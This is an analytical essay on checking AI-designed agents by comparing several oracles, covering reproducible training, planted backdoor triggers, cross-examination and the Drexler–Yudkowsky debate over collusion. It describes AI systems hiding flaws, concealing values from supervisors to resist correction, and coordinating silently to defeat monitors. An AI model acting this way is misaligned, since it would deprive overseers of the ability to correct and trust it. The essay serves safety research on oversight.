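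His next post, *Making it harder for an AGI to "trick" us, with STVs* (2022), applies the idea to whole oracles. (STVs, or "specialized transparent verifiable programs", are the small programs he wants.) If two methods of making an AI safe both look promising, he would build an oracle with each and compare their answers. He argues that it is harder to make different implementations fail in the same way, and harder still if different AIs wrote them. Barstad reports no experiments, and he leaves open how far people could rule out hidden behaviour.

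### Steps with one right answer

Bostrom's comparison works only if honest oracles give matching answers. Asked to design a safe agent, two honest oracles would write different programs, and the comparison program would withhold both. The Schelling point argument has the same limitation, because it assumes there is one truth and many lies, but there are many sound agent designs as well as many flawed ones.

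Exact comparison works for compilers because the parent compiler's source determines what the output must be. Some steps in building an agent also have a determined output. If an oracle delivers the agent as source code, double-compiling can check the compiler that turns the code into an executable. That check doesn't need a second oracle, but it doesn't detect flaws in the source code.

Training can in principle be made exactly reproducible too. The oracle could deliver a complete recipe that includes the training program, every example in order, the starting weights, the settings and the random seed. A second laboratory could then follow the recipe and compare its weights with the first laboratory's, bit for bit.

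In practice, rounding can make two runs of the same training produce different weights. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but have the same problem, and processors that work in parallel may add numbers in whatever order they become ready. A tiny difference early in training can grow into very different weights. To get identical weights, the laboratories would have to fix the order of every sum, which can slow training down, and use hardware that rounds in the same way.

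A match would show that the weights came from the recipe, so the comparison would expose someone who had replaced the weights afterwards or slipped in examples that the recipe doesn't list. But if the listed examples include 200 that teach the agent to obey a secret password, both laboratories will produce an agent that obeys it. People would still have to search the examples, as they have to read a compiler's source, and the experiments on subliminal learning suggest that they can find only harmless-looking examples and still miss something.

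A full rerun also takes about as much compute as the original training. The developer can instead save the weights at 1,000 points during training, and the checker can rerun only some of the intervals between them. Ten randomly chosen reruns have about a 65% chance of including a tampered interval if there are 100, but only a 1% chance if there is one. The checker should choose the intervals after the developer has handed over the saved weights. Armstrong gives the same advice for spot-checking an oracle's answers, since an oracle that can tell which questions people will check may answer those differently.

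Another step with a checkable result is rewriting a program without changing what it does. Barstad suggests having an AI rewrite code to make it easier to read, then supply a proof that the old and new versions always behave alike. A simple program can check the proof. If the two versions differed on even one input, that would refute the proof and cast doubt on the whole proof system. Any flaw in the original would survive the rewriting, but a reader might notice it more easily.

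Exact comparison of two oracles' answers is most informative when a question has one right answer and an enormous number of wrong ones, as with a file of weights. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a certain program can ever send a message without the user's approval, has only one wrong answer. Two oracles that are both wrong will therefore always agree, so agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

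It would be better to ask for a proof of the answer. Bostrom points out that finding a mathematical proof may take insight beyond human ability, while a simple mechanical procedure can check it. If the proof holds, a second oracle is unnecessary. The hard part is then stating precisely what the proof should prove. A reader who replied to Barstad called finding the right specification one of the biggest challenges in this kind of work, and doubted that people could safely leave it to an unfriendly AI.

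### Flaws that pass from one AI to the next

One contributor to an AI-safety forum has argued that Thompson's attack could work on an AI that builds its own successors. In the contributor's example, a supervisor asks the AI what kind of future it values, gets a disturbing answer, and tells it to correct this in the next version. The AI could comply, or it could build a successor that keeps the old values, hides them when the supervisor asks, and passes on both the values and the concealment. Every later version would give the right answer in either case, so the supervisor couldn't tell whether the values had changed. The contributor concludes that nobody could ever fully trust a correction to such an AI, even after verifying every input to the training.

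Double-compiling provided a check on compilers after people had said they could not be checked. Whether a similar check is possible for an AI built by an older AI depends on what the old AI does when it builds the new one. If it only runs a fixed training program on recorded data, a laboratory can repeat the run without the old AI and compare the weights. A flaw that the old AI inserted during the original run would show up as a difference.

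If the old AI writes the examples, grades the answers or decides how to train its successor, its judgement helps determine the successor's weights. A laboratory could give that job to another AI, but it would then get different weights even if both AIs were honest. The argument is stronger in this case, which is also the more likely one if people build oracles to help with the difficult parts of designing an agent.

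One reply in the forum discussion was that an AI would have no reason to alter the low-level software that runs it, since most changes would only break it. This doesn't answer the argument, because the AI could pass on its values through the training examples without changing the software. Another suggestion was to build agents from small, well-tested parts that the higher levels can't modify. This would limit what a hidden flaw could do, though the planning component could still contain one.

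### Running both agents

A laboratory can also build both agents, run them in the same simulated situations, and compare their actions. This is back-to-back testing with agents instead of ordinary programs.

Like N-version programs, two sound agents may disagree. Suppose a user asks two office agents to arrange a meeting. One proposes Tuesday and the other Thursday, and both days are fine. Colleagues then reply differently to each agent, so the agents have different inputs from the second step on. The tester could instead put both agents in the same recorded situation at every step and compare only their next actions, but this wouldn't show where each agent's own choices would lead.

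Comparing results is more practical than comparing actions. Both office agents should leave a meeting in the calendar, with no other appointments cancelled and no documents sent outside the company. Checking only these results ignores most harmless differences between the agents, but it can miss a flaw that affects something else.

Even a small rate of harmless disagreement creates a lot of work. If two sound agents disagree on 5% of a million tests, people have 50,000 cases to examine, which takes more than 4,000 hours at five minutes each. If one of the agents does have a real flaw, it may account for just one of the cases.

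Some disagreements will come from vague instructions. Barstad suggests checking for this vagueness beforehand by searching for programs that fit the same description but behave quite differently. He also suggests having one system turn a description into code and another turn the code back into a description, then repeating this several times with separate systems. If the meaning changes, the description was probably unclear or one of the systems altered something.

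### Rare triggers

Random tests are unlikely to include a rare trigger. If a planted flaw responds to 1 input in a billion, the chance of meeting the trigger at least once in a million random tests is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1%. For a 95% chance, the tester would need about 3 billion tests, which take almost a year at 100 tests a second. A second agent doesn't improve these odds. It helps the tester recognise a wrong action once the trigger has come up, but doesn't make the trigger come up any more often.

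The flaw can still matter once the agent is in use. If a million people each give the agent 1,000 inputs a day, the trigger will occur about once a day. If an attacker chose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary use, ordinary inputs will never reveal the flaw, but the attacker can activate it at any time.

Comparison is more useful against rare triggers if the second agent keeps running after the tests. Suppose a bank lets an agent transfer money only if a second agent, given the same information, approves. When the trigger appears, the first agent attempts a bad transfer and the second, which doesn't have the flaw, refuses. This works even if nobody found the trigger in advance. But the bank has to pay for two agents, and every harmless disagreement delays a payment, so the arrangement is better suited to a few irreversible actions than to everything an agent does. It also fails if both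 agents respond to the same trigger.

Another approach is to search the design for exceptions. Barstad gives the example of a calculator with special circuitry for 237 + 418, which an ordinary calculator doesn't need. A tester who picks sums at random from the million possible pairs of numbers below 1,000 probably won't try this one soon, but someone who examines the circuits can see the exception at once. Barstad would therefore have programs look for small changes to the code that alter only a few outputs. He would be most suspicious of a change that had a large effect on outputs people can't verify and no effect on those they can.

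Legitimate designs also contain code that rarely runs. An aircraft's program has instructions for an engine fire, and removing them would change nothing on most flights. A second design can help distinguish such code from a suspicious rule, because a sound design will probably also have instructions for an engine fire but is unlikely to have a matching rule for one particular date or password. The search requires a design that people or programs can separate into parts, such as source code. In trained weights, such a rule may be spread over millions of numbers, and nobody can delete it like a line of code.

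### Having each oracle examine the other's design

In *cross-examination*, people ask each oracle to find flaws in the other's design. The two designs don't need to be similar. An oracle can work out what would trigger a flaw by reading the design, whereas a tester would have to guess. For example, if the code compares its input with a stored password, the oracle can read the password in the code.

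Bostrom suggests showing a single untrusted oracle a supposedly safe AI design and asking whether it can identify a significant flaw and explain it in twenty words or less. He recommends asking few such questions and not dwelling on the details of the answers, because an oracle skilled at manipulation might need very little text to influence its readers.

The most useful answer an oracle can give about a design is an input that makes the agent misbehave. People can check it by running the agent on that input in a simulation, so they don't have to trust the oracle that found it. A general remark that a design seems unsafe is much less useful, because people would have to judge the oracle's argument, and a dishonest oracle could use such remarks to discredit a sound rival design.

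Barstad would restrict the answers in a similar way, by letting the AI only highlight passages of code and supply example inputs. In his post, an imaginary friend points out that an example input can itself be text and therefore carry a message. The friend adds that the AI, like a magician, can draw attention away from one passage by highlighting another. Barstad partly answers these objections by proposing to record which changes people made because of the AI's suggestions and track what the program would have done without them.

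The second oracle may find nothing even if the design is flawed. The flaw may be too hard to find, as most bugs were for the coding agents that Paina and colleagues tested. If two such reviewers each miss 80% of the flaws, together they miss 64% if their misses are independent and 80% if they miss the same flaws.

The second oracle may also share the misconception that caused the flaw. Suppose both oracles learned that an agent is safe as long as it asks for permission before acting, but neither learned that an agent can phrase the request so that people always say yes. The first oracle designs an agent with this weakness, and the second approves it. Language models that grade each other already show a similar problem. Alternatively, the second oracle may see the flaw and choose not to report it, which would require some form of coordination.

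When answers can be checked but checking them all would take too many resources, Bostrom suggests checking a random sample. If the whole sample is correct, people can be fairly confident about most of the rest. For an agent, experts would thoroughly examine randomly chosen parts of the design. This is a good way to find careless work, but it can easily miss a single planted flaw. If one of a design's 10,000 parts is bad and the experts examine 1,000, they have a 90% chance of missing it. Bostrom adds that sampling can't help with answers people are unable to verify, because a dishonest oracle could tell the truth only when it expects them to be able to check.

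### A cause that affects every design

All three checks become weaker if the designs share a flaw, and a calculation shows by how much. Suppose each oracle's design has a 0.10 chance of being flawed. Of this, 0.05 is the chance that something in the oracles' shared training, such as a false claim in texts that all the developers used, makes every design flawed. The rest comes from mistakes that each oracle makes independently.

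Let q be the chance that an oracle makes such a mistake when the shared cause is absent. The two sources have to add up to 0.10:

0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.0526.

Two designs are both flawed if the shared cause is present, or if it is absent and each oracle makes its own mistake:

P(both flawed) = 0.05 + 0.95q² ≈ 0.053.

Each design has a 10% chance of being flawed. If the flaws were independent, the chance that both designs are flawed would be 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%. But if the first design is flawed, the second has about a 53% chance of being flawed too.

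With n designs, the chance that all are flawed is 0.05 + 0.95qⁿ, which can never fall below 0.05:

| Number of designs | All flawed, with the shared cause | All flawed, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.0526 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0501 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0500 | 0.00001 |

The second oracle removes nearly half of the risk, and later ones remove almost nothing.

Suppose that people compare the designs and accept them only if there is no disagreement, as Bostrom proposed for answers. For simplicity, we assume that the comparison reveals a disagreement whenever some designs are flawed and others are sound, but never when all are sound or all are flawed. Two designs then pass about 91% of the time, and the chance that a passing pair is flawed is 0.0526/0.9053, or 5.8%. If flaws were independent, it would be 1.2%.

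Requiring more oracles to agree eventually makes agreement less reassuring. With 20 oracles, at least one often makes a mistake of its own. The chance that all 20 designs are sound is only 0.95 × (1 − q)²⁰, or about 0.32, while the chance that the shared cause spoils all of them is still 0.05. If all 20 agree, the chance that they are flawed is therefore 0.05/0.37, or about 13%, which is higher than for a single unchecked design. The customer accepts fewer flawed designs overall than with one oracle, but also rejects most of the sound ones.

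Making the shared cause of flaws less likely helps much more than adding oracles. If its probability falls from 0.05 to 0.01 while each design's total chance of being flawed stays at 0.10, the chance that two designs are both flawed is about 0.018. A customer who can't do both should improve the separation between the first two oracles rather than add a third.

The figures 0.10 and 0.05 are illustrative. The measured overlap in language models' errors doesn't translate directly into the chance of a shared cause of flaws in agent designs. The calculation also covers planted flaws if 0.05 is the chance that one attacker has reached something all the oracles depend on.

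### What to separate

Bostrom's oracles differ slightly in code and information, so they would probably share most of their errors. Models from different companies differ more than that, and their mistakes still overlap considerably. Armstrong expects oracles to avoid telling the same lie if they are quite different, but making them that different would require separate versions of several things that AI developers now tend to share.

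The largest overlap between separately trained oracles is their training data. A laboratory could divide its texts in two and train one oracle on each half. This works well against an attacker who planted a few documents, because those documents may all end up in one half. It works less well against a popular misconception, which will appear in both. Somebody would have to recognise the misconception before they could remove it from one half.

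Using oracles from separate developers protects against an insider at one company and against mistakes in one company's software. The protection is weaker if the companies use the same software libraries, buy data from the same supplier, or train on each other's answers. Customers may not know about such links, as with the two nearly identical models from Google and Writer.

The methods used to make the oracles safe should differ as well. Barstad's suggestion of using two such methods is more promising than changing only the network's architecture. If one method has a weakness that leads oracles to conceal things, an oracle made with the other may not have it. Both methods may still depend on people rating the oracle's answers, and the raters could then cause the same failure in both oracles. Even different raters could reward the same convincing but wrong explanation if they follow the same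 instructions, so different people should write each set of instructions.

Even completely separate oracles receive the same request. If that request describes safety badly, they may all follow it correctly and design agents with the same flaw, just as programmers implemented the same mistakes from a shared specification. The customer could have two groups write the request separately and compare the two versions before giving either to an oracle.

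Separate training is expensive because the customer has to pay for a second oracle instead of a second answer from the first. With a fixed budget, each oracle gets less data and computing power, and will probably make more mistakes of its own. Separation can still be worthwhile. If it raises each design's chance of being flawed from 0.10 to 0.14 but lowers the part of that chance that comes from shared flaws from 0.05 to 0.01, the chance that both are flawed falls from 0.053 to 0.027. The comparison will also raise more alarms, and the customer needs a way to repair the designs after each one.

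### A test with planted flaws

Experimenters could test how well the checks work by planting flaws and seeing which ones the checks find. Karger and Schell's trap doors in Multics and Wheeler's trial with a subverted Lisp compiler were tests of this kind. For agent designs, one team would plant the flaws and another would look for them without knowing where they were.

Several oracles should each design a small agent that can do no harm, such as one that sorts messages in a simulated office. The first team would leave some designs alone and alter others, for example so that the agent forwards confidential messages when a certain phrase appears. The triggers should range from fairly common to extremely rare, and some flaws should be in the source code and others in the weights. In some pairs only one design would have the flaw, and in others both would. The second team would then apply each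 form of comparison with a fixed budget of time and computing power. Another group would examine single designs with the same budget, to show whether the second oracle helped.

Adding flaws to finished designs can't measure the effect of shared training, so the experimenters would have to introduce them through the training data. They could add documents with a false claim about safe design to the training data of one oracle, or of both, and see how often the resulting designs contain the corresponding flaw. Repeating this with different developers, methods or raters, changing one thing at a time, would show which kind of separation reduces shared flaws.

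The experiment needs enough flaws to estimate the detection rate precisely. If the checks find 45 of 60, the measured rate is 75%, but the true rate could be between about 63% and 84%. Even if they find all 60, their true miss rate could be 1 in 20. The experimenters also have to count false alarms on sound designs. If 1 design in 100 is flawed, and the checks detect 75% of flaws but also flag 10% of sound designs, only about 7% of the designs they flag are flawed.

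The results would apply most directly to flaws like the ones the experimenters planted. Flaws planted by people might be easier to find than flaws in a highly capable oracle's designs. The experimenters could partly correct for this by rewarding an oracle for designs whose flaws get past the checks. That would give a better idea of the worst case if the oracle tries its best during the test.

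## Whether oracles could coordinate on a hidden flaw

An oracle that expects people to compare its design with another oracle's can choose a flaw with the comparison in mind. The student programmers and language models in the earlier experiments weren't trying to get a flaw through. When they gave the same wrong answer, it was because they had made similar mistakes, which is an accidental correlation. Two oracles that each wanted a flaw to get through might produce a strategic correlation, choosing the same flaw because each had worked out what the other would do.

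Error rates on ordinary tasks limit only the chance that oracles share a flaw by accident. Suppose a developer gives two oracles 10,000 ordinary design tasks and never finds the same flaw in both answers. If the next task is like the others, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of a shared flaw is below about 3 in 10,000. But an oracle that wants to put a flaw into a powerful agent has no reason to risk discovery on an ordinary task, so it could do all 10,000 perfectly and wait until it is asked to design the agent. Yudkowsky (2022) argues more generally in *AGI Ruin* that a strategically aware AI can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, even about how capable it is.

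The similarity of two oracles' ordinary mistakes doesn't reliably show whether they are coordinating on a hidden flaw. Subverting two compilers requires an outside attacker, but this coordination does not, because the oracles designing the agents may themselves be the attackers.

How much the oracles have to agree on depends on the check. They don't have to agree on anything to get past random tests, since each can plant a different flaw with its own rare trigger. If a second agent has to approve the first one's actions, both agents must respond to the same trigger, and there may be trillions to choose from. If each oracle examines the other's design, both only have to say nothing about the flaws they find, which makes cross-examination the easiest check for two dishonest oracles to defeat.

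### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks developers can prevent this. He made the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He recalls that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the idea.

Drexler doesn't claim that oracles never collude. He is answering people who say that highly capable AI systems always will, and one workable arrangement in which they wouldn't is enough to refute that. He assumes that developers can control what information each oracle receives, both in training and in use. He then lists six conditions that make collusion harder:

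- There are many actors.
- Collusion fails unless all of them take part.
- They have different histories and opposed aims.
- They can communicate only through a few limited channels.
- Each makes a single decision, and the others can observe little of what it does.
- They don't share knowledge of the circumstances that matter for a plan.

Drexler argues that developers have other reasons to create most of these conditions. Competing proposals and independent critics improve the answers, and a model that stays fixed between questions gives more stable results.

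A small calculation shows why the number of actors matters. Suppose each of n oracles can either report a flaw or keep quiet about it. An oracle that reports gets a reward worth R to it. If all of them keep quiet, the flaw succeeds and each gets something worth V. If any oracle reports, those that kept quiet get nothing. An oracle that thinks each of the others will keep quiet with probability q, independently, does better by keeping quiet only if

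qⁿ⁻¹ × V > R.

If V is 100 times R, an oracle in a group of two does better by keeping quiet whenever q is above 1%. In a group of 20, q must be above about 78%. Collusion is therefore easiest with two oracles, which is also the cheapest arrangement for a laboratory.

Adding oracles helps only if a single objection can stop the design. If 20 oracles vote and the majority decides, 11 of them can approve a flawed design. One critic of Drexler's argument points out that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a large one can more easily find enough allies for a coup. The comparison fits a majority vote, but not a rule that lets any single objection stop the design. The developer can choose that rule, provided that each objection has to include an input that makes the agent misbehave.

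Differences in history and aims are harder to guarantee. A developer can use different training data and give the oracles opposed jobs, for instance by rewarding one for designs that survive examination and another for the flaws it finds. But nobody can yet confirm that such training produces opposed aims, and the oracles need checking precisely because their aims are uncertain. Their histories will also overlap as long as developers train on much the same text. Copies of a single oracle are the extreme case, and Drexler accepts that for some purposes they have to count as one source of information.

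Communication is easier to control. The developer can run the oracles on separate machines with no network connection and give each one only the request. Cross-examination reopens a channel between them, because the second oracle reads the first one's design, which can contain a message.

An oracle that makes one decision and has no memory of earlier questions can't reward another for keeping quiet about a flaw last time or punish it for reporting one. A developer can easily arrange this for short questions, but designing an agent usually takes many rounds of drafts, tests and repairs, and each draft carries information into the next round. If the developer also trains the oracles on the results of the comparisons, the training may reinforce flaws that the comparisons missed.

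A developer might instead try to give an oracle only short-term aims. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, gives the example of an AI that seeks power only within the next few hours, and so has no reason to behave well now to gain power later. Such an oracle would have no use for a flaw that helps it only after a year. Whether training can reliably produce such aims is uncertain, and the post's author guesses that AI systems without such limits will eventually be more powerful.

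The last condition, ignorance, conflicts with the task, because an oracle that knew nothing about AI or deception could hardly design a safe agent. Language models also learn from published text, which includes proposals for comparing oracles. A developer can still withhold how many oracles there are, who trained them and how people will check the answers. It can even choose the second oracle after the first has delivered its design, as a defender using diverse double-compiling can choose the trusted compiler after the attack.

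Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in a reply to Drexler. He thought it safer, though still very dangerous, to build one AI that thinks only about a single engineering problem than a group of AIs that watch each other for deception. AIs in such a group have to be good at reasoning about minds, and Yudkowsky would rather have an alarm go off as soon as an AI starts reasoning about minds at all.

### The case for expecting collusion

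The calculation above multiplies the oracles' chances of keeping quiet, as if each decided independently. Yudkowsky in effect argues that they wouldn't. If each oracle can predict that the others will reach the same conclusion it does, either all keep quiet or none do, and 20 oracles can coordinate as easily as two. In *AGI Ruin* he says the natural outcome is for 20 superintelligences with different goals to cooperate with each other but not with people.

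In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs nanotechnology and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while a second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer doesn't need to know what the checker wants. It can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If a checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a motive to approve the designs. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences couldn't do this. In his simpler version, the designer hides another AI inside the design, and a superhuman checker can see that this hidden AI would divide the gains between the designer and the checker.

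The simpler version doesn't need an exotic decision theory, but it requires the checker to read the design. Two oracles that never see each other's designs can't make such an offer. They would have to reach an understanding without communicating, and *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that very capable AIs could. On this argument, some methods of reasoning are better than others, so all such AIs would eventually adopt the same ones. Each could then predict the others by examining its own conclusions, and they could keep to a bargain without anyone proposing it.

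This argument has a gap, because oracles that reason alike but know different things may reach different conclusions. Drexler's condition about shared knowledge is meant to produce this result. And even if each oracle correctly predicts that the other wants to cooperate, it can't infer from that which of several trillion triggers the other will choose. The gap is much smaller if the oracles only have to keep quiet about a flaw.

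Drexler addresses the worst case, in which nearly isolated superintelligences infer that others like them exist. He thinks they would also infer the existence of systems unlike them, including judges and competitors, and would conclude that collusion was risky. The strength of this argument depends on the judges and competitors the developer has actually built.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, puts more weight on motive. Its page *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* compares the plan to a city of sociopaths governed by a few children. The children reward any sociopath who informs on a plot, but this stops working once the sociopaths are strong enough to take the children's treasure. AIs with other aims have even more at stake when asked to help make a superintelligence safe, because they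 lose their last chance to take control if the work succeeds.

This makes V enormous in the calculation compared with any reward R that people can offer. If V is a million times R, each of 20 oracles does better by keeping quiet whenever q exceeds about 48%. With only two oracles, each does better by keeping quiet at almost any q. Large rewards for informers would therefore help only while people still control something the oracles want and can't take. But the calculation leaves out any penalty for failure. An oracle that expects people to shut it down after a failed attempt has more to lose by keeping quiet, at least if it cares about what happens to it.

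*If Anyone Builds It* raises a practical dilemma about the monitors, which must be clever enough to understand the tricks of the AIs they watch but not so clever that people have to worry about the monitors too.

Some people doubt that AIs with different aims would unite at all. Those who think they would compare humanity to a pre-industrial tribe visited by two industrial nations. A commenter on *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* objects that such nations fought each other, and that tribes took sides. Another participant in these discussions replies that the European powers often cut their native allies out of the final settlement anyway. Both can be right, but a temporary rivalry may be enough for a laboratory checking a design, since one oracle only has to expose the other's flaw. If each exposes the other's, the laboratory is safe but has no design to use.

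The two sides are also arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky accepts that some possible set of 20 superintelligences would include one that betrayed the rest. He doubts that this helps, because developers can build only the kinds of system that their training methods produce. Drexler's argument therefore requires that someone can build a suitable arrangement and know that they have, not just that one is possible.

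### Pairs and large ensembles

One participant in the debate finds Drexler's argument convincing for large ensembles, but thinks they need careful design. For a game between two players with few restrictions, such as a debate between two AIs, he sides with Yudkowsky and expects collusion to become nearly certain as the players become more capable.

His other suggestion is to give AIs jobs in which a bad answer can waste time but can't produce a wrong result. Suppose a program searches for the shortest route through 50 towns, and an AI suggests which routes to try first. The program discards a group of routes only if it can prove that all of them are longer than one it has already found. A dishonest AI can slow the search, but the program still returns the shortest route. An agent design can use this division of labour for any property that people can state precisely enough to prove. Colluding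 AIs could then do little more than waste time, however many there were.

How urgent the problem is depends on when oracles become capable of the reasoning Yudkowsky describes. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that AI systems will help substantially with safety research before they are catastrophically dangerous. He also thinks that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. But he agrees that people would have very little chance of keeping control if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were already running. Yudkowsky could believe that relatively weak systems would fail to cooperate, but he asks what people could do with them that would prevent a disaster when someone builds stronger ones six months later. Drexler would use the weaker systems to work on defences, such as designing protective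 technology and searching for an attacker's best plans.

### Capability, similarity and the evidence so far

Greater capability mainly makes it harder to keep oracles isolated and uninformed. A more capable oracle is better at inferring that others exist, guessing how people will check its work, and hiding in its design a message that only another oracle will notice. *If Anyone Builds It* says that separately trained models can already send each other secret messages.

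Using many oracles gives less protection when the oracles are similar. Twenty oracles with the same training may all keep quiet for the same reason, just as 20 programs may all fail on the same hard input. The two problems may also be linked. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, which is a reason not to assume that models' strategic choices would be independent, though it doesn't prove that those choices would be similar.

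More direct evidence comes from games where players must coordinate without communicating. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions that earlier researchers had asked people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. One question lists Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, and two players earn points only if they choose the same place. The score is the chance that two randomly drawn players match, multiplied by the number of options, so with five options random choice scores about 1 and perfect agreement scores 5.

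When asked to coordinate, a mixed group of seven open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Models from the same family matched more often than the mixed group did. On the Nottingham questions, three Llama models scored 2.50 as a group, and people scored 2.18. This supports Drexler's condition about different histories, although the mixed models still matched far more often than they would have by chance.

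Most people chose Florida. The models tended to choose the first place listed, which is a poor strategy when the order varies. When the instructions recommended an option entirely different from the others, they almost always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. A few words in a shared request can greatly improve coordination. A developer might reduce the risk of coordination by wording the request differently for each oracle, though the requests must still ask for the same agent.

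Aharon and colleagues varied how much the GPT-oss models reasoned before answering, and found no clear improvement in coordination with more reasoning. The larger model often wrote an elaborate justification and then picked the first option in a shuffled list. For models of that level, this is evidence against the argument from shared reasoning, which holds that better reasoning naturally leads AIs to the same choice. But GPT-oss is well behind today's leading systems, and even further behind the superintelligences that the argument is about.

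Model size did help in a bargaining game, where the players' interests partly conflict. Two players separately assign each disc on a board to themselves or to the other player, and both lose 20% of a disc's value if they disagree. GPT-oss played against recorded human choices. The smaller model averaged 28.5 points and the human player 18.8. The larger model also averaged 28.5, but the human player's average rose to 32.0. The larger model avoided penalties for disagreement without lowering its own score, which is the skill that two oracles with different aims would need.

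These were harmless games with published rules, a short list of options and an open instruction to match or to score points. Choosing one of five places is far easier than settling on the same secret trigger, so the results are weak evidence about whether two oracles could plant matching flaws. They are more relevant to cross-examination, where each oracle chooses only between reporting a flaw and keeping quiet. Experimenters could test that case directly by offering several models a shared reward if a harmless planted flaw passes and a smaller individual reward for reporting it, then varying the number of models, how closely related they are and the size of the rewards.
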